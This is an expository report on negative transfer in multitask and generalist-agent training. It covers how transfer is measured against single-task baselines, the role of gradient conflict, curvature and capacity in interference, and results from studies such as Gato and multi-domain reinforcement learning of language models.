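# Negative transfer in multitask training and the safety of generalist agents

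## What negative transfer is and how it is measured

Negative transfer occurs when training one model on several tasks makes it worse at some of them than a model trained only on those tasks. A task is a kind of problem with its own inputs, goal and score, such as one video game or one type of office request. A domain is a family of similar tasks, such as Atari games or coding. Machine-learning researchers have studied the effect since 2005, at first in small classifiers. It now also matters for safety, because developers build agents that use a single trained model for many kinds of work.

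### How one model learns several tasks

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights start out random, and so does the output. A loss function compares each output with the desired one and gives a single number, the loss, which is high when the output is bad. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight slightly the other way:

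new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Training repeats this step many thousands of times or more. In multitask training the loss is a sum over tasks, L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where each w sets how much a task counts and all the task losses depend on the same network weights. A step that lowers the sum can still raise the loss on one task. The tasks can be mixed together (joint training) or come one after another (sequential training).

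Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow, as Zhu (2026) describes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, its surroundings change, and a reward signal measures how well things went. Taylor and Stone, in *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this method from ordinary supervised training because the learner is never shown the correct action.

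A generalist agent is one model that takes actions in many domains with the same weights. DeepMind's Gato, which played games, captioned images and moved a robot arm, was an early example. Zhu describes the aim of such an agent as maximizing expected reward, averaged over environments and tasks. By this measure, training succeeds if the average rises, even if the agent gets worse at particular tasks.

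### Transfer gain

The basic measure is a subtraction, done separately for each task:

transfer gain = score after multitask training − score of the single-task baseline

The single-task baseline is a model trained only on that task. A transfer gain below zero is negative transfer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, use the same subtraction and train both models for the same number of steps. When the score is an error or a loss, lower is better, so the subtraction must be reversed, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

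The gain is measured separately for each task, so one model can gain on some tasks and lose on others. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026) describes using one network for four plasma-monitoring tasks at a fusion experiment in China. The ten best conventionally trained multitask models all did worse than the single-task baseline at predicting disruptions but better at distinguishing high from low plasma confinement. When single-task models served as teachers during training, the ten best multitask models beat the baseline on all four tasks. So the same tasks can show negative transfer under one training method and none under another.

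Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, built that dependence into their definition, which compares the same method's performance with and without the other data. They rejected two alternatives. The first would define negative transfer as the best possible method with the extra data doing worse than the best possible method without it. This can never happen, because a method can ignore the extra data. The second would define it as a given method with the extra data doing worse than the best possible method without it. Nobody can measure the best possible method, and a poor method would count as a case of negative transfer even if it never used the extra data.

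### What the baseline has to match

Comparing two runs of the same method, one with the other tasks and one without, leaves several possible explanations for a difference in performance. Adding the other tasks to the existing training makes the run longer, while keeping the run the same length leaves less training for the original task. In both cases, the tasks share weights that a single task could have used alone.

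A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An agent with a billion weights trains on 400,000 examples, split equally among expense claims and three other kinds of office work, and sees each example once. After training, it handles 74% of new expense claims correctly. Four different specialists, each trained only on expense claims, could serve as the baseline.

| Specialist used as baseline | Expense claims in training | Specialist's score | Agent's transfer gain |
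|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, same data on the task | 100,000 | 70% | +4 points |
| Same size, same total compute | 400,000 | 81% | −7 points |
| Quarter size, same data on the task | 100,000 | 66% | +8 points |
| Quarter size, four times the data | 400,000 | 72% | +2 points |

The agent is the same in every row. It shows positive transfer when compared with a specialist of its own size trained on the same claims, but negative transfer when compared with one of its own size trained with the same computing power. If the second specialist is shrunk to a quarter of the size and still trained on its 400,000 claims, the agent shows positive transfer again.

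All of these baselines are valid. Matching the data on the task tests whether the agent learned anything useful about claims from the other three kinds of work. Matching total compute shows what the developer gave up by not using the whole run for claims. The last row is closer to the comparison a buyer would make. Four such small specialists, one for each kind of work, would together have as many weights as the agent. They would also take about as much compute to train, because compute grows roughly with weights times examples.

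Researchers have used all of these comparisons, sometimes without saying which. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained the multitask and single-task networks on the same cases, tried several sizes of single-task network, and disregarded the amount of computing used. This comparison is matched on data and somewhat favours the specialists. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, kept the data mix fixed and varied the size of the model. One language pair had 15 million sentence pairs, a fifth of the training data. On that pair, multilingual models with 11 million and 44 million weights did much worse than models trained on that pair alone, a model with 176 million showed no harm, and one with about 705 million did clearly better.

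*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs on multilingual text, uses two baselines. One of its scores compares a model trained half on a target language and half on another with a model trained on the target alone. If the single-language model needs d tokens (word pieces) to reach a certain loss and the two-language model needs s, the score is 2 − s/d. The score is zero when the mixed model needs twice as much text, because both models have then read the same amount of the target language. A mixed model that needs one and a half times the text scores +0.5, which counts as positive transfer even though it took 50% more training, and so more total compute, to reach the same loss. *ATLAS* also compares models of the same size trained on the same total amount of text. In that comparison, the loss on each language rises steadily as more languages are added,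 though less so in larger models.

Their fitted formula for the loss separates the two effects. The part that depends on model size grows with the number of languages K, as K to the power 0.11, because the languages compete for space in the weights. The part that depends on data per language shrinks, as K to the power −0.04, because training on one language helps a little with the others.

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning. Taylor and Stone distinguish a "total time" scenario, which counts the learner's training on earlier tasks, from a "target task time" scenario, which does not count it. Most of the research they surveyed used the second, which makes transfer look more beneficial.

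To help identify which task is causing harm, *BandiK* (2025) compares training on the full mix with training on the mix minus one task. If another task improves when, say, travel bookings are removed, travel bookings were hurting it. This comparison can reveal harm even when the overall transfer gain is positive, because the remaining tasks may more than make up for the harm.

A report of negative transfer is hard to interpret unless the baseline is stated. The fairest baseline for testing whether tasks interfere with each other in shared weights is a single-task model of the same size, trained on the same data for that task. If the baseline is instead matched on total compute, the multitask model has trained less on the task, so a lower score could reflect interference, less training, or both.

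### A task that only got less practice

That mixture is a hard case for the definition. Suppose training on the other three kinds of office work had no effect on how well the agent handles expense claims. The agent would then score 70%, the same as the specialist trained on the same 100,000 claims. Its transfer gain would be zero against that specialist and −11 points against the one trained on 400,000. It seems odd to call the second result negative transfer when the other work had no effect.

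The definition can stand if the baseline is stated with it, because a developer with a fixed budget does get a model that is worse at processing expense claims. Adding more claims to the training mix would restore the score here, but when training on one task harms another, the developer may need a larger model or separate weights.

The literature tends not to separate negative transfer from the effect of training less on a task. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists unequal amounts of data as a cause of negative transfer, along with dissimilar tasks and conflicting gradients, because the larger task dominates the updates and leaves the smaller one too little influence. Shaham and colleagues found that a language pair's share of training was one of three main factors in negative transfer, along with model size and the amount of data on the pair. They trained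 their models for up to 100,000 steps, so a pair with a small share probably also got less training, which may explain some of the harm they measured. However, a small share did not always cause harm. In their largest model, one pair's loss improved by over 10% even though the other languages had 32 times as much data.

### Interference, forgetting and other neighbours

Interference happens during training, when an update that helps one task harms another. Negative transfer is a result measured at the end of training, and interference may or may not lead to it. The starved expense clerk is a case of negative transfer without interference. Interference can also occur without negative transfer. Mueller and colleagues measured gradient conflict, the disagreement between tasks over which way the weights should move, and found that more of it went with worse optimisation but was almost no help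 in predicting the final score on new data. The terms are used loosely, and Shaham and colleagues write "interference" for what this report calls negative transfer.

Forgetting is the loss of an ability already learned, caused by later training on something else. It is measured against the model's own earlier performance, whereas negative transfer is measured against the specialist and so can occur on a task the model never did well. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described severe forgetting in neural networks as "catastrophic interference", a name that has made the two easier to confuse.

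The "safety tax" is the amount by which safety training reduces a model's usefulness. It resembles negative transfer from safety to skill. Measuring it does not show whether the reverse happens, with training in skills weakening safe behaviour, which matters more for safety.

Negative transfer can't be identified from accuracy alone, so it must be distinguished from plain failure on an unfamiliar task. Wang and colleagues had a program sort photographs of objects into 31 categories, with product pictures from Amazon as the extra data. In one test, they corrupted most of the Amazon pictures and their labels, and gave the program no labels for the photographs it had to sort. It got only 12.9% right, but this was positive transfer because without the Amazon pictures it would have got about 3%, which is chance. In another test, the Amazon pictures were clean and half of the training photographs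 had labels. Accuracy reached 84.5%, but the transfer was negative because the program did 4.6 points better without the Amazon pictures.

### Origins

Psychologists used the term "negative transfer" before computer scientists did, to describe old habits that interfere with new learning, as when a driver used to a manual car stamps on a clutch that an automatic does not have. In machine learning, Caruana (1993), in *Multitask Learning*, proposed training one network on several related tasks so that each would help the others. In a longer 1997 paper with the same main title, Caruana trained a network to steer along simulated roads while it also learned eight side tasks, such as finding the edges of the road. Its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best single-task network. On one side task, it did slightly worse than the best network trained only on that task, and the paper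 has a short section on cases where transfer hurts performance.

In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) studied the harm that transfer can cause. Their program predicted whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, using 2 to 32 of that person's past decisions and another person's records. The other person's records improved the predictions when the two people were similar and worsened them when they were not. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) credits this as the first study of negative transfer in the field.

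In the meetings experiment, the harm shrank as data on the target person grew. Wang and colleagues later found the opposite. With 70% corruption, adding the Amazon pictures raised accuracy by 17.2 points when none of the target photographs were labelled, but lowered it by 18.8 points when half were. The difference probably comes from the methods. The meetings program could treat two people as less related as it received more data, while the image classifier kept forcing both sets of images into a shared representation.

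Caruana could accept such harm to the side tasks because they were there only to help the main one. He warned in his 1997 paper that training many tasks together does not mean one model should then perform them all. Developers of generalist agents do want one model that does every task, so they cannot ignore the tasks that joint training makes worse.

This change is the basis for three inferences about safety. The first is that interference between tasks makes generalist agents harder to predict. The second is that safe behaviour learned on some tasks may not appear on others, or may fade with later training. The third is that the number of tasks an agent has trained on is a poor measure of how general it is.

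## How tasks interfere inside one network

The usual explanation for interference is that the gradients of different tasks point in different directions. The harm this does in a single small step can be calculated directly from the gradients, but most of the evidence since 2022 suggests that these conflicts explain little of why a finished model does badly at a task.

### One step on two tasks

Take two tasks with losses L₁ and L₂ and gradients g₁ and g₂. Each gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. A training step on the summed loss moves the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂), where η is the step size. If the step is small, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient times the movement, multiplied weight by weight and added up. This operation is the dot product, written g₁·g₂. It is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. For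 task 1 it gives

change in L₁ ≈ −η g₁·(g₁ + g₂) = −η(‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂)

where ‖g₁‖ is the length of g₁. The squared length is what task 1 gains from its own gradient, and the dot product is the effect of task 2's. The loss on task 1 therefore rises when g₁·g₂ is below −‖g₁‖².

Suppose the network has two weights, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). The summed gradient is (−1, 1). Its dot product with g₁ is −1, so the loss on task 1 rises by η. Its dot product with g₂ is 3, so the loss on task 2 falls by 3η. The total loss falls by 2η, so the step counts as an improvement by that measure.

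Task 1's loss rises here partly because g₂ is more than twice as long as g₁. The usual measure of direction alone is the cosine, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and here it is −0.89. Two gradients of equal length at that angle would have lowered both losses. When the cosine is negative, a small step raises a task's loss only if the other task's gradient is more than 1/|cosine| times as long as its own. That threshold is 1.12 at a cosine of −0.89 but 10 at −0.1, so slightly opposed gradients raise neither loss unless their lengths are very unequal.

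### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative. Their method, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves other gradients alone. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁ becomes g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and likewise for g₂. In the example, g₁·g₂ is −2 and ‖g₂‖² is 5, so g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4). The other gradient becomes (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Together they make (0.2, 1.4).

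| Update | Combined gradient | Task 1's loss | Task 2's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | rises by η | falls by 3η | falls by 2η |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | falls by 0.2η | falls by 1η | falls by 1.2η |

Both tasks now improve, but the total loss falls less. The two steps are equally long, so the difference isn't due to PCGrad taking a shorter step. When steps are small, a step along the summed gradient lowers the total loss the most for its length. So if the aim is to minimize the total loss, gradient surgery can only help in a single step when that step is too large for this to hold.

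Yu and colleagues accepted that conflict is not harmful on its own. They attributed the harm to a "tragic triad" of conditions occurring together: conflict, a large difference in gradient length, and high curvature, which means that the slopes change quickly as the weights move. They proved that one PCGrad step reaches a total loss at least as low as a plain step does if the conflict, curvature and step size are all large enough. In their experiments on multitask reinforcement learning, PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points.

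### Curvature, capacity and scale

Curvature can also raise a task's loss even when the tasks' gradients point the same way. Suppose the network has one weight, x, currently at 0.1, and task 1's loss is 10x². The gradient is 2, so with a step size of 0.05, training on task 1 alone would move x to 0, where the loss is lowest. Now add a second task whose gradient there is also positive, at 6. The combined step is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which moves x past the minimum to −0.3 and raises task 1's loss from 0.1 to 0.9. The small-step formula predicts a fall of 0.8.

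This especially affects tasks the network has already learned. At a minimum of a task's loss, a step in any direction in which the loss curves upward worsens performance on the task, but the formula predicts no change because the gradient is zero.

Limited capacity differs from the other causes of interference because no training method can remove it. Suppose two tasks share a single weight w and have losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². The sum is lowest at w = 2, where each task has a loss of 1. At any w from 1 to 3, changing w can improve one task only by making the other worse, and the set of these compromises is called the Pareto front. If each task had its own weight, both losses could be zero.

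At w = 2 the two gradients are 2 and −2, so they conflict completely. The same is true at any minimum of the summed loss where the two tasks' gradients aren't both zero. So strong conflict late in training may be a symptom of too few weights. PCGrad can't help at such a minimum, because it reduces exactly opposite gradients to zero.

The last proposed cause is a difference in scale between tasks. If one game gives rewards in the thousands of points and another gives a single point for a win, the first can produce far larger gradients, and the summed gradient will mostly follow the first game's. Giving a task a larger share of the training data has a similar effect, because it increases that task's weight in the loss. Developers who notice the problem can easily correct it by rescaling the rewards or changing the task weights.

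### Specialised optimisers against a plain sum

By 2022, researchers had proposed many optimisers that adjust task gradients during training. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared PCGrad and several others with training on a plain sum of the task losses. They used three image benchmarks and Meta-World, a set of 10 or 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum when it was combined with standard single-task techniques, such as stopping early and penalising large weights. If conflict between task gradients were the main cause of negative transfer, the specialised optimisers should have produced better models. They were also slower. One run on the 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

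Earlier papers reported that PCGrad outperformed the plain sum on these robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did so badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards were not normalised to a common scale. They also proved that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at each step, with partly random weights when there are more than two tasks. In the worked example, weighting g₁ by 3 and g₂ by 1.4 gives (0.2, 1.4), the same step as PCGrad.

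Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese. They tuned the task weights by varying the French share of the training data from 10% to 90%, and plotted the two losses against each other. The specialised optimisers' results all fell on this curve, so a fixed weighting could have matched each of them. This held even though they had chosen a small model to increase interference and so favour the specialised methods.

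Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. The plain approach, with a split of roughly 30 to 70 between the languages, then gave better results on new text than any specialised optimiser. They suspect that many published gains came from poorly tuned baselines. In their experiments, shifting a coarse grid of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as rerunning the best setting with new random seeds.

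These two papers are old, and neither covers reinforcement learning of large language models. They showed that removing conflict gave no reliable advantage over well-tuned ordinary training on the benchmarks of the time. The criticism is still current. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which merges gradients from different wordings of the same task, reports similar evidence from its own competitive baselines.

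### Conflict and performance on new data

Mueller and colleagues found that gradient conflict hardly predicts the final score. One possible explanation is that conflict stops training early, leaving the multitask model with a higher training loss. To check this, they compared single-task and multitask models when both had the same training loss on the task. In one experiment, they split a set of clothing photographs in half and trained on the first half together with either the second half or a copy of that half with scrambled labels. Performance on new photographs improved with the correct labels and worsened with the scrambled ones. Both effects were visible when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value.

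So the models already differed in how well they handled new examples, although they fitted the old ones equally well. The researchers then tried three measures that other work had linked to such differences in single-task training: the sharpness of the loss around the current weights, the agreement between gradients from different examples, and the Fisher information, which here measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. None of them separated the tasks that gained from those that lost. For example, joint training on 20 sets of images raised accuracy on fish by 3.5 points and lowered it on large carnivores by 3.4, while sharpness rose by nearly the same amount for both. When the researchers varied the tasks trained alongside fish, the combination with the most gradient conflict gave the best accuracy on fish.

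These were mostly small image classifiers that saw the same examples many times. Training loss is a better guide to performance on new data when training data are plentiful. In Xin and colleagues' French and Chinese models, results on training text closely matched results on new text. With scarce Romanian data, the trade-off seen in training disappeared on new text. An explanation based only on training loss is therefore weakest for tasks with little data.

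Other tests of gradient conflict had similar results. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. *ForkMerge* (2023) showed that conflict does not necessarily lead to negative transfer, and that negative transfer was more likely when the training mix differed more from the target task's test data. This suggests that extra tasks can do harm in a way that has little to do with gradient conflict. They may teach the network features that fit the training mix but suit the target task poorly.

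Language-model pretraining has little gradient conflict to remove. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on six languages and found that the cosine between two languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1. At that angle, one language's gradient would have to be ten times as long as the other's for a small step to harm the other language. Gradients from six kinds of English text mostly agreed, and PCGrad did about as well as ordinary mixing.

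*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) is more favourable to gradients. In molecular property prediction, it reports a correlation of 0.94 between gradient alignment and measured relations between tasks when every task used the same molecules. The correlation weakened as the tasks shared fewer molecules. When two tasks have no inputs in common, their gradients differ partly because the inputs differ, and the cosine similarity between the gradients doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. This makes it hard to interpret for an agent's coding problems and customer emails, which have no inputs in common.

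### Damage from one step to the next

A cosine compares two gradients at the same weights, but in training each step changes the weights before the next. Lin, Wang and colleagues studied successive steps in *One Step, One Lead* (September 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with four billion weights for one step on mathematics and then one step on chat. They measured damage as how much the chat step raised the loss on separate mathematics answers. In a set of 16 such runs, the two gradients were aligned in nine, but some of those nine still suffered substantial damage.

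Across 32 runs, the correlation between gradient conflict and damage was −0.19. For conflict measured within separate parts of the network, it was −0.22, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. A measure of "backtracking" had a correlation of 0.40 with damage, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69. This measure picks out the word pieces in mathematics answers that the mathematics step had made less likely and the chat step then made more likely again, partly undoing the mathematics step.

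This is good evidence that tasks can interfere even when their gradients are aligned, but weaker evidence that conflict is irrelevant. The overall conflict score is zero for every aligned pair, so it cannot rank those runs. Each step used only two prompts, which made the gradients noisy, and Lin and colleagues updated only the last layers, about 2.5% of the weights. Backtracking can also be identified only after the damage is done. When they tried to predict which of the lowered word pieces would rebound, movement in the first step scored 0.567, where 0.5 is chance, and an estimate based on curvature scored 0.498.

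Lin and colleagues also compared optimisers over full training runs. Applying gradient surgery separately to parts of the network raised a 30-billion-weight model's average score from 0.430 to 0.456 but lowered an 8-billion-weight model's from 0.351 to 0.327. Their own method, which counteracts backtracking, outperformed both surgery and ordinary training on each model. However, they did not compare it with a plain sum of the task losses with tuned weights, and earlier claims for such methods had failed in that comparison.

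### Where the damage arises and how it can be undone

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, June 2026) trained a model of similar size on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model's mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 at the end, a case of forgetting. In a separate run that mixed all four domains, the overall cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero, because consistent conflict in some parts of the network cancelled consistent agreement in others.

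The researchers then looked for where the two domains overlap in the network. Training on one domain barely changed 77% to 89% of the weights, and the neurons (small processing units) that changed most were largely different from domain to domain. But of the neurons most active on either mathematics or question answering, 51.5% were among the most active on both, compared with less than 30% when creative writing was paired with any other domain. Training on one domain can therefore affect another even when the two change different weights, because both use many of the same neurons.

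They tested this by undoing part of the question-answering training. They selected neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot, and had moved in opposing directions for the two. These made up 1.3% of the total, and resetting them to their earlier values recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy. Resetting the same number at random made mathematics slightly worse. Resetting a broader 9.8%, which included parts of the attention layers, recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. After all four stages, a short extra round of mathematics training brought the mathematics score back up from 57.66 to 66.04. Since this took so little training, the later stages had probably not erased much of the ability.

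To explain this, Ding and colleagues split the damage from later training into two terms:

change in loss = g·δ + ½ κ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the total movement of the weights during the later training, g is the mathematics gradient before it, and κ is the average curvature along the way. If mathematics training has nearly converged, g is close to zero and so is the first term. Small changes can then do serious harm in directions where the loss curves steeply. Before question-answering training began, the curvature along the changes that were later reversed was 4.5 to 7.4 times that along random changes.

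The repair experiments are the strongest part of this work because they intervene on the network. The evidence for curvature is less direct. The researchers did not measure the average curvature over the whole path, which their formula requires, and the curvature along the same direction had become negative by the end of question-answering training. They also ran each training schedule only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

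*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict them. It found that a smaller model kept improving when trained by reinforcement learning on one reasoning domain after another, but got worse when trained in the same stages to imitate correct answers. Reinforcement learning moved the weights over a hundred times less than imitation did, and in nearly perpendicular directions for different domains. The method scores several of the model's own answers to each question relative to their average. These relative scores add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels out.

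Zhu and colleagues conclude that perpendicular updates explain why the tasks coexist. Ding and colleagues also measured nearly perpendicular gradients, but their model lost almost nine points in mathematics. The results are compatible because the bound in Zhu and colleagues' paper covers only the dot product of the gradients and leaves out curvature. Zhu and colleagues also used a model with fewer weights and trained only a small added set of them, which may have limited the damage.

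### Which causes remain supported

Limited capacity is the best-supported explanation for interference, at least in small models. Xin and colleagues enlarged their translation model from 120 million to 187 million weights and improved the whole trade-off curve between tasks. This slowed training about as much as computing a separate gradient for each task would. The improvement doesn't prove that interference fell, because a larger model would also translate each language better if trained on it alone. Shaham and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared multilingual models with models trained on a single language pair. Multilingual training harmed performance on one pair with a lot of training data, but the harm disappeared as the models grew. Both studies cover only translation, so they don't show how much capacity an agent needs for many kinds of work.

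There is also good evidence that differences in gradient scale distort training. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, found that multitask training differed from single-task training mainly in how the gradients varied in length. They found no evidence that opposed gradients are a problem specific to multitask training. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found the same imbalance in language models trained by reinforcement learning, even when every task was sampled equally often. The squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, as if arithmetic had a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training.

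Wu and colleagues then gave more training to tasks with larger gradients, and the average score fell in five of six comparisons. They did not test whether equalising the gradients would produce a better model, so it is partly an inference that the imbalance does harm. On a benchmark of street scenes, where one task's loss was about ten times the other's, Xin and colleagues got most of their best results by giving the larger loss less than a fifth of the weight. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights worked well enough on the same benchmark. Differences in scale probably matter, but not in every case where the losses look unequal.

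Directional conflict occurs in single training steps and in parts of the network, and the opposing changes that Ding and colleagues reversed were among those that did damage. But measuring the conflict as a single number for a whole network has repeatedly failed to explain which tasks end up worse. Curvature is a plausible reason for this, especially when one task is trained after another, but there is little direct evidence. Ding and colleagues leave measuring curvature along the full path of training to future work.

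## When training on many tasks helps and when it harms

Gradients are a poor predictor of which tasks joint training will harm, so researchers mostly find out by training a generalist and comparing it with specialists. The results vary widely. A generalist did better than a mathematics specialist in one study and worse than one in another, and researchers only partly understand why.

### Gato and the Atari gap

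*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, which remains the best-known early test of training one model on many tasks. Gato had about 1.2 billion weights and learned by imitation, predicting the actions in recordings of separate specialist agents that had learned games and control tasks by reinforcement learning. It also trained on text and captioned images. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A model of the same size and design, trained only on recordings of 51 Atari games, beat the average human on 44. The recorded agents had played below human level on the other seven, so by this measure the Atari model did as well as its data allowed.

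The gap of 21 games could come from interference, too few weights or less training on each game, as in the earlier example of the expense claims. The 51 games made up 9.5% of Gato's training, and 28 further Atari games another 10%. Gato trained for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens in total, so roughly 50 billion came from the 51 games. The recordings of those games contain only 1.26 billion tokens, so Gato went through them about 40 times. A model trained only on those games for as many steps would have gone through them more than 400 times.

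Forty passes is a lot of training, and a network usually learns less from late passes than from early ones, so too little training seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of it. A fairer test would train an Atari model for a tenth as long and see whether it still beat Gato. The count of games may also exaggerate the harm, because a small drop in score can put a game just below the human average.

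Reed and colleagues thought that more weights, or reinforcement learning instead of pure imitation, might close the gap. They had kept Gato small so it could control a robot arm in real time. They also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million weights, and average performance rose with size for the same amount of training. A specialist model would probably have improved with size too.

Gato lost less in other domains. On the hardest level of a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, it scored 75%, compared with 77% and 90% for two published models trained on that level alone. It was about as good as a single-task model at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm. Another model, with 79 million weights (a fifteenth of Gato's size), learned all 50 of Meta-World's similar robot-arm tasks together, with an average success rate of 96.6%.

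### Learning new tasks after pretraining

Training on many tasks might also help a model learn new ones faster. To test this, Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of training and fine-tuned the 364-million-parameter version on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared four starting points: pretraining on everything, pretraining on the new task's own domain, pretraining on text and images only, and no pretraining.

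Pretraining on all the data worked best for swinging a pole upright on a cart, followed by pretraining on the same domain, while pretraining on text and images made no difference. The top two were the same for a Meta-World assembly task, but pretraining on text and images did worse than no pretraining, a case of negative transfer. Text and images helped in a 3D foraging task, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural. Pretraining on that task's own domain already brought the score close to the maximum, so adding the remaining data brought no further improvement.

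On the last task, the Atari game Boxing, the network with no pretraining seemed to do better than all the others. The researchers suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. But that data included dozens of other Atari games, and pretraining on those alone didn't help either. Two games that ran on the same console may have little in common for a network to learn.

The largest benefit came on the robot arm. In all of Gato's stacking data, the red block went on the blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to collect, the full-size Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a model trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. The comparison slightly favors Gato, because adding simulated demonstrations to its fine-tuning also improved the result.

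In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built an open successor to Gato less than a sixth of its size. They found that the agent learned to act better when it also had to predict its next observation, much as side tasks had helped Caruana's network to steer. They set by hand how much each task counted. For example, they weighted errors on Meta-World actions 50 times as heavily as usual in the loss, and sampled three of the text and caption datasets ten times as often as others. They chose these numbers by rule of thumb and expect a more systematic method to do better. A generalist like this one may therefore trail a specialist on some task because its training tasks were poorly weighted.

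### What one kind of puzzle teaches another

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, measured how training in one domain affects others, using a system of 179 visual puzzles and games. With reinforcement learning, they trained on one category of puzzle at a time a model that reads images and text, then tested it on held-out puzzles from six categories. They compared its scores with those from before this training, so the changes don't measure transfer gains over a specialist model.

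Training on logic puzzles raised the score on "cognition" puzzles, such as mental rotation, by 11.0 points, while training on cognition raised the logic score by only 5.8. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that some skills are prerequisites for others, but part of the difference arises because the cognition test is easier to improve on. Cognition scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after training on any of the other five categories, and logic scores by 7.8.

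Geometry was the main source of harm. Training on it cut the score on multi-step puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1 and the score on algorithmic tasks from 3.6 to 2.5. Many of the geometry tasks ask for a single quantity, such as the area of a shape. The researchers think the model learned to read off an answer at a glance, which fails on tasks that require step-by-step work.

The table of results also suggests that training on a domain is not always the best preparation for new tasks in it, though the paper does not dwell on this. Among the specialist models, the one trained on algorithmic tasks scored 4.5 on held-out algorithmic tasks, while the one trained on logic scored 5.8. On graph problems, the model trained on puzzles scored 2.6 and the one trained on graphs scored 1.3. These scores are too low to be strong evidence.

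The effects were larger in games that last many moves. Training on one of four games and testing on another raised the score in 11 of the 12 possible pairings. Training on Minesweeper raised the score on FrozenLake, in which the player crosses an icy grid without falling into a hole, from 0.3 to 45.3. The exception was training on FrozenLake, which lowered the score on the number game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. Meng and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious, local moves, which suit FrozenLake but not 2048, where the player has to reorganise the whole board.

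These experiments show how narrow training affects tasks left out of it. Joint training may have different effects, because a model that is also trained on puzzles loses reward whenever it answers one without working through it.

### Reinforcement learning on a mix of domains

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives the most favourable results for joint training. It starts with a language model of four billion weights, already trained to imitate 14 million examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to train one copy on a mix of mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and workplace tool use, and five other copies on one of these domains each.

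The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks. It scored 81.2 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 77.7 for the mathematics specialist, and 60.7 on tool use, compared with 59.1. It lost by about two points on both coding benchmarks and practically tied on one of the science tests.

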